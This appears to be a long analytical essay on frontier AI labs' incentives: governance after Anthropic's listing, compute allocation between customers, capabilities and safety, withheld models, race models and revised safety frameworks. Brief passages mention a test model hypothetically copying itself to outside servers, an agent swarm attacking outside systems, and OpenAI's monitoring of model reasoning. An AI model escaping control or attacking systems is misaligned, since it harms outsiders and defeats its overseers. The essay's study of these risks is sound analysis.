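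Anthropic gave outsiders little power to prevent a decision made for reasons other than profit. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers have more influence through contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing. According to Sharma, shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year to enforce the trust agreement in court. Vonk (2026) explains in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders' extra votes will pass to ordinary shareholders only when fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds those votes.

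Anthropic's founders warned investors that the mission might cost them money. Vonk reports that in a letter published with the prospectus, they kept the option of moving more slowly for safety's sake, even if that put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and promised to keep advertising out of Claude. The prospectus itself is worded more cautiously. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible.

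These statements are better evidence than a website slogan, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But having the option to slow down does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The warning may also protect the founders if they later sacrifice profit for any reason they can connect to the mission, including winning a race.

The listing also tests the founders' resolve every quarter. According to Nolan, Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. The founders can outvote unhappy shareholders, but a lower share price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of the staff's shares.

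### Staff

Researchers can leave, and rivals will hire them. OpenAI, for example, lost the people who built Anthropic, its strongest competitor, because it disregarded a few employees' objections.

The resignations of autumn 2026 have had less visible effect. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over safety, and on the day of the company's listing he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic went ahead with the listing and with a business plan built on AI that improves AI. Amodei did call for pacing that September, but he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems.

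Resignations can even weaken the constraint. The people who object most strongly leave first, and those who stay own shares that gain value if the company succeeds. Google's experience suggests that victories for staff may not last. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

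Staff will also have less leverage if AI takes over their work. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", Nolan reported. A lab that needed few researchers could ignore a walkout, and it would reach that position at about the time recursive self-improvement made a decisive lead look possible.

### Where mission and profit diverged

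A stated mission is weak evidence of a lab's motives because a purely commercial lab would want one too, if only to attract staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to put its mission first or profit first, and that 95% of mission-first labs and 80% of profit-first labs would publish a noble mission statement. Reading such a statement raises the probability that the lab is mission-first from 50% to only 54%. Seeing the lab take a step that costs it money, and that 30% of mission-first labs but only 5% of profit-first labs would take, raises the probability from 50% to 86%. The cases worth examining are therefore those in which following the mission cost a lab money.

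OpenAI's record mostly suggests a profit motive. It described its mission in its tax forms for 2022 as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. The form it filed in late 2025 omits both "safely" and the words about financial return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of "safely" with the restructuring into a for-profit company. OpenAI can argue that it needed the capital to stay at the frontier, as its charter required. The foundation's large stake is weak evidence of a motive other than profit, because state attorneys general were supervising the restructuring.

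The clearest example of a lab giving up revenue is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost federal business and warned investors that other customers might hesitate. The refusal may have pleased its staff, but a company interested only in sales would probably have accepted, as would one that wanted its own country to have every possible military advantage. The refusal is therefore evidence of a principle that limits both motives, at least when the loss is of this size.

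Anthropic's other sacrifices were smaller. Refusing advertising costs it little because business customers who pay by use supply about 80% of its revenue. Holding back Mythos cost it some sales, but only until it released a public version. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the "real test" will come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has passed a moderate version of that test by accepting losses that a fast-growing company could absorb.

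Google DeepMind gave away predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which is hard to explain by revenue alone. But the cost was small next to Alphabet's profits, and the gift was more about science than power over rivals. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it gave up little by doing so because, as Zuckerberg explained in 2024, selling access to models was not its business.

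Musk's conduct is the most informative about strategic beliefs. In March 2023 he incorporated xAI, now SpaceXAI, and later that month signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. xAI started as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024. Musk had feared since OpenAI's early days that someone else would control AGI, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI and later founding xAI.

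## Prices, releases and the use of computing power

Despite Musk's fear that someone else would control AGI, SpaceX rents computing capacity to two rivals, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A company that thought a lead would soon be decisive would have little reason to do this, because the rent could hardly make up for the progress its rivals would make with the chips. A lab's prices, releases and use of chips are the most visible evidence of what it values, but some of this evidence would no longer be informative if the lab came to value dominance above sales.

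### One pool of chips, three uses

A lab's chips can serve customers, make models more capable or make them safer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) sets out the trade-off using the same scenario as in the earlier model of racing labs, with an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Let *K* be the lab's computing power, *x* the share for capability research and *i* the share for customers. Then

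research speed = *φ*√(*xK*), and value to customers = √(*miK*),

where *φ* measures how much the current model helps with research and *m* is the model's quality. Both rise tenfold over the period. The square roots mean that each extra chip adds less than the one before, in either use.

Gan asks how a regulator should divide the chips, and caps the research share at its starting level of 50%. But the same equations can describe a lab that takes chips from its customers to finish sooner. In the table, safety research stays at 5%.

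| Research share | Customers' share | Takeoff period, months | Loss to customers at a given date and model quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18.0 | 0% |
| 60% | 35% | 17.0 | 12% |
| 70% | 25% | 16.2 | 25% |
| 80% | 15% | 15.5 | 42% |
| 90% | 5% | 14.9 | 67% |

The first ten points save a month, and customers lose 12% of the value they receive. The last ten save about 18 days, and customers lose another quarter of that value. A lab that depends on sales would stop early, while one that expected a few weeks to be decisive would keep going.

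Gan's model doesn't include prices. But if customers pay what their last unit of computing power is worth to them, cutting their share from 45% to 25% raises the price by about a third and reduces revenue by about a quarter. Actual demand may respond less to price. Gan cites estimates that a 10% rise in the price of tokens reduces short-run use by only slightly more than 10%. In that case, the same cut would take away almost half of customers' computing power and raise prices by about 70%, but reduce revenue by only about 6%. A lab that did this alone would lose more, because customers could switch to a competitor. The calculation fits better if the lab has a clearly superior model or if all the labs raise prices together.

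Revenue would be a poor warning of a change in a lab's motive, and the price of its best model would be a better one. The pace of releases could also mislead. A lab could start selling a new model every month while keeping a stronger one for its own researchers, and public benchmark scores would keep rising.

Even if a lab openly cut service, its customers could not tell from the cut where the chips had gone. In Gan's model, a regulator trying to make catastrophe less likely allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers give up chips at a constant rate, safety research can grow from 5% to 14.8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If they give up more at the beginning, it falls to 52% for the same total loss, because knowledge gained early protects against every later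 danger. Under the second plan, customers start with 24% of the chips and later return to 45%. Customers would see the same cut if a lab moved those chips into capability research, which would make catastrophe more likely.

The regulator could also take chips for safety research from capability research. This gives safety research more time before each new model arrives, but it delays better models for customers and postpones the day when capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers could then use almost all of those chips, they lose a lot from the delay, and the chips for safety should come from their share instead. If they could use no more than their present 45%, capability research should give up some chips too. It should do so whenever the final customer share is below 63.5%.

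The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. When research already uses more than 64% of computing power, slowing it causes so little delay that research should be worthwhile in either case.

### How the labs divide their chips

Estimates of the share of computing spending that goes to research have moved in opposite directions for the two independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gan cites figures that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's computing bill in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, a research share of about 60%. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 62% of its computing bill went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Those minimums include free users and ordinary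 internal use, so the research share is lower.

Anthropic's paying customers were probably getting more computing power even as their share of it fell. They accounted for at most 27% of an $8.9 billion bill, or up to $2.4 billion in six months, compared with about $2.7 billion in all of 2025. Their falling share therefore probably doesn't mean that Anthropic is turning away from the market, since a company that expects its market to keep growing would also invest heavily in the next model.

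Anthropic describes its computing power in the filing as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests it could move chips to research quickly. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that labs may have no operational control over the chips their cloud partners use to serve customers. A lab might not need to take chips from customers, though. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A lab preparing for a race could try to outbid other users for the rest without its own customers noticing.

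### Models that labs have held back

Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for about two months before it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos had written an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in only 31 minutes.

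Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Fable has extra filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model (Quartz, 2026). More than 95% of early sessions never triggered these filters. Anthropic later changed the biology filter to block fewer harmless requests, according to its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*.

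This pattern fits a fear of misuse well. Anthropic restricted the abilities that could do the most immediate harm and sold the rest. A lab guarding its route to recursive self-improvement would have withheld programming, the ability it would most want to keep. But Anthropic markets programming as one of Fable's main strengths, and improved it again in Fable 5.1 that September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

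Anthropic also acted partly out of fear of copying. Quartz reports that the filters block prompts that Anthropic identifies as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. This is a mild response, since a lab that feared copying above all would not have sold the model.

Chips were scarce too. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to the June 1 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Samaa TV reported that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22, after which they would have to pay for their use unless Anthropic found enough capacity to extend the offer. Scarcity explains this rationing but not why Anthropic refused Mythos to most customers at any price, since a seller with too few chips can charge more. Anthropic instead priced Fable 60% below the restricted preview of Mythos.

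A government can also create a gap between what a lab has and what it sells, and such a gap is not evidence of what the lab wants. Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 for part of the summer. Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, attributes the suspension to a US government restriction prompted by fears that the model could be used as a cyberweapon.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon more quickly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, announced the model on October 28 and called it the company's strongest. Only some cybersecurity teams could use it at first. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners, which Flynn (2026) had introduced in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Applicants had to pass a background check, record their use and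 keep access within their own security teams, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Thirteen days after the announcement, on November 10, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

A delay of 13 days is too short to protect a strategic lead. If competitors need six months to catch up, the delay costs Google about 7% of the income from its temporary premium. Google more plausibly delayed the release to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got the model. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, which might also account for some of the delay. Scarce chips are a weaker explanation, because Google announced the same low introductory price for Carbon as for its previous model, Argon.

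It is harder to tell why OpenAI held back its mathematics model. In October 2026 Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Mowshowitz wrote that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Proving theorems is not dangerous in the way that hacking is, although a model this capable might also be good at hacking. OpenAI may also have had too few chips to offer the model widely, or may have wanted to show the model's abilities without letting rivals train on its answers. A company trying to conceal a decisive lead would not usually announce hundreds of results, though a strategic motive is still possible.

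The four explanations lead to different expectations about what a lab will hold back next, and for how long:

| Reason for withholding | What the lab would hold back | When it would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Hacking, biology and similar abilities | When safeguards work, or when anyone can get the same ability elsewhere |
| Scarce chips | Models that are expensive to run, through high prices or quotas | When it has more capacity |
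| Fear of copying | Any ability that rivals could imitate | When rivals have caught up |
| Strategy | Abilities that speed up AI research or have military uses | Not while it believes the lead matters |

Francis argues that if foreign companies can copy any model on public sale, selling the next one may not be in America's interest. He proposes that the government help pay for the best models and keep their full abilities for itself and its partners, while labs sell weakened versions to the public. He expects commercial models to mostly stagnate as AI takes over more of AI research.

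That has not happened in the months since his essay appeared in August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, twelve weeks after Fable 5, at the same basic price and with a 75% cut in the charge for material the model has already processed. Google released Argon to everyone on October 13 and Carbon four weeks later. These releases are only moderate evidence for the commercial reading, because Francis's prediction depends on AI research becoming largely automatic, and the high-prize lab in the earlier example also sold every model until it thought a decisive lead was likely enough.

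### Hidden progress makes restraint harder

A delay between building an AI model and releasing it can also change how other labs behave. In the version of their model described earlier, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. They also consider a version in which a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the company deploys the new AI model.

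Suppose two companies are each holding themselves to half of their maximum speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If its rival takes four months to find out, the cheater gains a lead of two months of full-speed progress. The rival can then speed up too, but both companies are now moving equally fast, so the gap never closes. A longer delay in detection gives the cheater a larger permanent lead, so the threat of a race deters cheating less.

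How long a lag the companies can tolerate depends on the danger. With the growth rates used earlier, pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive any lag if it is 1 or more. Between these values there is a maximum. Taking a year as the unit of time and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their own illustrations, the formula gives:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
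|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 1 month |
| 0.75 | about 3 months |
| 0.9 | about 7 months |

The numbers of months are only illustrative, since a discount rate of 3 a year means the companies care very little about profits more than a year away. The more important result is that longer secrecy can make an agreement collapse, and when the danger is moderate, a few extra months can be enough.

A lab that conceals a model because it fears misuse gives its rivals the same cause for suspicion as a lab that conceals one to get ahead. But a lab can withhold a model from customers without concealing it. Anthropic announced Mythos, Google published Carbon's test results on the day it restricted access, and OpenAI published its model's mathematics, so rivals could learn roughly what these models could do even though they could not use them.

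Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that an AI model brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. But a real lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and that model might act against the lab's wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this danger in AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secret progress could therefore be more valuable and more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh assume.

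They suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on progress inside a lab. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this can help, but that the information may still be incomplete. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

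Anthropic's redactions in METR's later assessment are equally consistent with a fear of being copied and a strategy of hiding its lead. But a lab determined to hide its lead is unlikely to have given METR such extensive access, or let it publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could not discuss. Pacing requires rivals to know how fast a lab is moving but not what methods it uses, so an evaluator could report only the speed, provided that rivals trusted its judgment.

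### Signs of a shift

The clearest sign of a strategic motive would be a gap between a lab's internal and public models that grew without a safety reason. The gap was about two months for Mythos and 13 days for Carbon. If it grew to six months or more for models whose dangerous uses the lab already knew how to block, concern about misuse would no longer explain it. Withholding a model that excels at AI research would also be more suspicious than withholding one that excels at hacking.

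A lab's reasons for keeping a model private will be easier to judge once competitors catch up. When an equally capable open-weight model is available, withholding the lab's own model does little to prevent misuse, and rivals would gain little by copying it. A chip shortage could still be an innocent explanation, but a lab short of chips should be willing to sell some access at a high enough price. If it still refused to sell at any price, that would suggest a strategic motive, unless a government had ordered it to refuse.

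A lab's financial accounts can help show how it uses its computing power if outsiders look at the amounts spent as well as the shares. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because that total is growing fast, customers can receive a smaller share and still get more chips than before. If the amount spent on serving customers fell while the total kept rising, and prices for the best model went up, Anthropic would probably be moving chips away from the market. Outsiders would then need to know whether those chips were going to capability research or safety research.

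Dealings between labs may give an earlier warning. SpaceX can earn money from its spare chips only while it is willing to lease them to Anthropic and Google. If it ended those leases without a better-paying customer and moved the chips to its own research, it would be giving up revenue to slow its rivals and speed up its own work.

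## Spending on safety

If a lab moved chips away from serving customers, it might use some of them for safety research. But "safety" covers two kinds of work with very different rewards. Product safety prevents failures that customers would notice, such as a coding agent that introduces bugs. Work on shared hazards tries to prevent rare catastrophes that would harm everyone, including people who never used the model. A large safety budget could go mostly to either, so its size alone is weak evidence of what the lab would do in a race for dominance.

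### What customers pay for

Trout sorts AI accidents by who gets hurt and by how rare and severe the accidents are. In a small product accident, a customer follows a chatbot's bad advice and is harmed. At the other extreme, a model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit serious cybercrimes before anyone can shut it down. The victims in that case are not customers, so they cannot punish the lab by buying from someone else.

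Competition works fairly well to prevent product accidents. Model outputs still include falsehoods presented as fact, which keeps models out of some high-stakes work, and Trout expects a company that fixed this to gain a substantial advantage. When products are close substitutes, companies may even spend more on safety than it is worth, because each hopes to take the others' customers. But competition has this effect only if customers can judge the product. Reviewers publicize a chatbot's mistakes, but a business that uses AI agents throughout its operations can hardly foresee everything that might go wrong.

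Work on shared hazards pays much less. Preventing a disaster that might never have happened brings no reliable advantage over competitors, least of all to a startup that has to show fast growth. The research also costs a lot upfront, and rivals can use the results. If five labs benefited equally from a $100 million project, one lab would gain by funding it alone only if the total benefit exceeded $500 million.

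A shared reputation gives labs some reason to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realized that one careless company could damage them all, and they set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants. But they acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator could revoke their licenses. They also expected to keep selling electricity, which made their reputation worth protecting.

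Lawsuits are a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI startups. A claim of that size is no longer a serious worry for Anthropic, given its reserves, though a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets. Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Their apparent belief that the race will decide humanity's future probably matters more.

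Trout works for an AI insurer and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that the market fails. His evidence of neglect is also fairly thin, consisting mainly of press reports about rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a safety team, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The argument about incentives is stronger, since it would apply to any industry with rare disasters and research that is easy to copy.

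### How much the labs spend

The best current figure is from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of research computing power in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI models used about 12%.

If research takes between 60% and 75% of Anthropic's computing power, safety gets about 4% of the total, close to the 5% in Gan's race model. That might be roughly $400 million of the company's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the entire bill for 2023 was only $433 million. A small share can therefore still pay for far more safety research than a few years ago.

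These are rough calculations from a company's own estimate for a single week. The percentage also does not show how much of the work concerned shared hazards, and a lab has some freedom in what it calls safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, and says they would probably change if labs agreed to slow down together. A series of audited figures would be much more useful than the July estimate.

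OpenAI monitors its more advanced models during training and testing by reading their step-by-step reasoning and looking for suspicious internal activity. OpenAI says this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use 2% of the total. OpenAI has not said how large the monitored share is.

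OpenAI also promised in 2023 to give 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled this promise. Jan Leike, who had resigned from the team, wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team's work supported this account.

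The money and staff that labs devote to safety are harder to measure. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's staff costs for 2025 at $2.9 billion. That figure includes safety researchers but doesn't show how many there are or what they work on. Epoch AI has no separate safety figure from the filings of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai either.

Publication counts don't reliably show how much labs spend on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the labs' published research with their reputations for taking safety seriously. But a reader points out in a comment on the article that labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models. This makes safety look like a larger share of their work than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of other science, which makes its safety share look smaller relative to its rivals'.

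### When dominance is at stake

A lab that stopped selling its best model would no longer need filters to keep customers from misusing it. The lab would still want the model to write reliable code, because its own researchers would depend on it.

Work on shared hazards would lose less if customers disappeared, since customers never paid for much of it. The greater threat is that time becomes more valuable, because a month of testing might now lose a lab the race rather than just some sales.

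A lab that loses control of its own AI does not win anything. Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 20% chance of losing control. Its chance of winning safely is 32%. A two-month test would halve the risk of losing control, but the delay would reduce the lab's chance of finishing first to 36%. Its chance of winning safely would then be 32.4%, so even a lab that cared only about winning should run the test. If the delay reduced its chance of finishing first to 35%, its chance of winning safely would be 31.5%, and such a lab should skip the test. The size of the prize does not affect this choice, because it multiplies both sides equally.

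Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that leads to a similar conclusion. In their model, a company can fail because its profits are too low or because an accident costs too much. If low profits are the main threat, the company takes even less care than one that is careless only because it could not pay for a disaster. If accidents are the main threat, it can take more care than is efficient. A lab that believes a decisive advantage is possible has more reason to fear falling behind, but it may also have more reason to fear losing control of such powerful AI. Its safety spending could rise or fall depending on which fear is stronger.

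However, self-interest motivates a lab to address only some of the dangers. It gives a lab reason to monitor its own models and protect their weights from theft. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, would be just as useful if the company had no customers. Self-interest gives a lab much less reason to protect outsiders from harms that would not stop it from winning, or to help society prepare.

### A race in the laboratory

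Few experiments have tested how people balance speed and safety in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

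In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a further 100 units, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

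The last two columns of the table give each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn about eight times as much as two who never did, yet more than half of all choices were Unsafe. The prize for a narrow victory helps explain this, because a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 even in this group.

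Both of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People behaved almost identically at maximum risks of 60% and 90% (the standardized difference, Cohen's *d*, was −0.03), and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. People in a 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, with standardized differences of 0.34 and 0.32 from the other two groups.

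The strongest other pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high (*p* = 0.002), which is like going from a 50% chance to 65%. An analysis that allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe than others gives odds only about 1.3 times as high (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

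The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048). This result was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe again instead rose by nearly a fifth with each step of lead. Being behind seems to have mattered in some situations, but the experiment does not establish that it generally drives people to take risks.

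Even a clearer result would be hard to apply to companies. The prize was always the same, so the experiment cannot show how players respond to a larger one. Players were not randomly assigned to be ahead or behind, and their positions partly reflected their earlier choices. A setback hurt only the winner, so players shared no hazard, and losers faced no penalty for the risks they had taken. The players also had no customers, regulators or staff, and only a few pounds at stake.

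### Making every lab spend more

If labs neglect shared hazards, a regulator might require them all to spend more on safety. Gan tests this in the model of three racing labs described earlier, in which the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%. Each lab must give a fixed share of its computing power to safety, but can choose how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

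| Required safety share | Research share chosen | Left for customers | Catastrophe, labs racing | Catastrophe, research held at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 46% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%. The last column, which follows from Gan's formulas, shows that the chance would fall to about 46% if the labs did not speed up. They speed up because safety research makes doing so less dangerous. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the benefit. It might cancel more, but at a safety share of 25% the labs have no chips left to move into research.

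Labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If it worked 25% better, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up in response. A common speed limit would reduce the chance much further, to about 4% with a 25% safety share.

Extra safety spending also achieves more when labs cannot respond by racing. Gan also runs the model of a regulated lab described earlier with a lower starting risk of 25%. In that version, moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts the risk to 14%.

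Labs in the racing model earn nothing from customers, so the model fits a lab that has come to value victory over revenue better than it fits an ordinary business. Gan notes that if such labs could choose what share to devote to safety, they would move chips from customers to safety. A race for dominance could therefore increase spending on both safety and capability research, so a growing safety budget would not show that a lab was slowing down.

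### Position or record

A lab is most likely to keep spending on control of its own models and protection of its secrets, because both help it win. Protections for customers should last as long as the lab sells the models concerned. Current spending on other shared hazards is a poor guide to later spending, because it is small and depends on leaders' beliefs and outside pressure. The delays it causes would also matter more to a lab that saw a chance of a decisive advantage.

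A lab's position in the race may influence its spending on safety, as several of the race models predict, but the evidence does not show that position predicts spending better than the lab's record does. In the experiment, the opponent's last move predicted a player's choice better than the player's own last move did, and more reliably than position. OpenAI was widely seen as the leader in 2023 and 2024, when its Superalignment team was short of computing power, which is a counterexample to the idea that being ahead lets a lab be careful.

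The lead among American labs can change within weeks. If Anthropic published weekly figures for the share of its spending that goes to safety, outsiders could see whether that share dropped when Anthropic fell behind or when a rival cut its own safety work.

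## Voluntary commitments and slowing down

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators monitor how much of its computing power goes to safety, but nobody could force it to keep that promise. Most of what labs have said about slowing down is also unenforceable. A lab keeps such promises because it expects to lose something later by breaking them, and it has less to lose if its leaders think market competition may soon end.

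### Why a lab keeps a promise nobody can enforce

The earlier calculation of when promises last left out interest. Suppose a good name is worth 1 to a lab every quarter, and the lab values a payoff one quarter away at 95% of the same payoff today. All the future quarters together are then worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19.

If breaking a promise would permanently destroy the lab's reputation, the lab keeps the promise unless the immediate gain from breaking it exceeds 19.

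Now suppose the lab's leaders see only an 80% chance, each quarter, that the market will still matter in the next one. The discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and the future is worth 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2. A gain of 5, which was far too small to tempt the lab before, is now large enough.

| Chance that the market still matters next quarter | Present value of a good name |
|---|---|
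| 100% | 19 |
| 95% | 9.3 |
| 90% | 5.9 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

If the gain from breaking the promise is 5, the tipping point is about 88%, so leaders who saw a one-in-eight chance each quarter that somebody would win outright would already break it. They would probably also expect to gain more than 5, since a few extra weeks of progress are worth more near the end of a race.

Customers have little reason to punish a lab for neglecting shared hazards, so a reputation for safety helps it most with staff, investors and governments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

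A lab can also rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. Suppose a lab that does this openly, with reasons, loses only a quarter of its reputation. That loss is 4.75 even if the market is certain to last, so the lab would rewrite any promise that prevented a gain of 5. The calculation therefore predicts few open breaches and many revisions.

### How the safety frameworks have changed

That is roughly what has happened to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others followed. The original version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by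 July 2026, five of them since that February.

Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave Anthropic's independent trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Others loosened it, including one in May 2025 that removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats a security standard had to cover. Anthropic (2026) lists the small lapses it found in the policy's first year. For example, the company finished one set of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others.

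The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

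Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, when doing so was easiest. Two weeks earlier it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. The timing fits the commercial prediction that a lab drops promises once they become expensive to keep.

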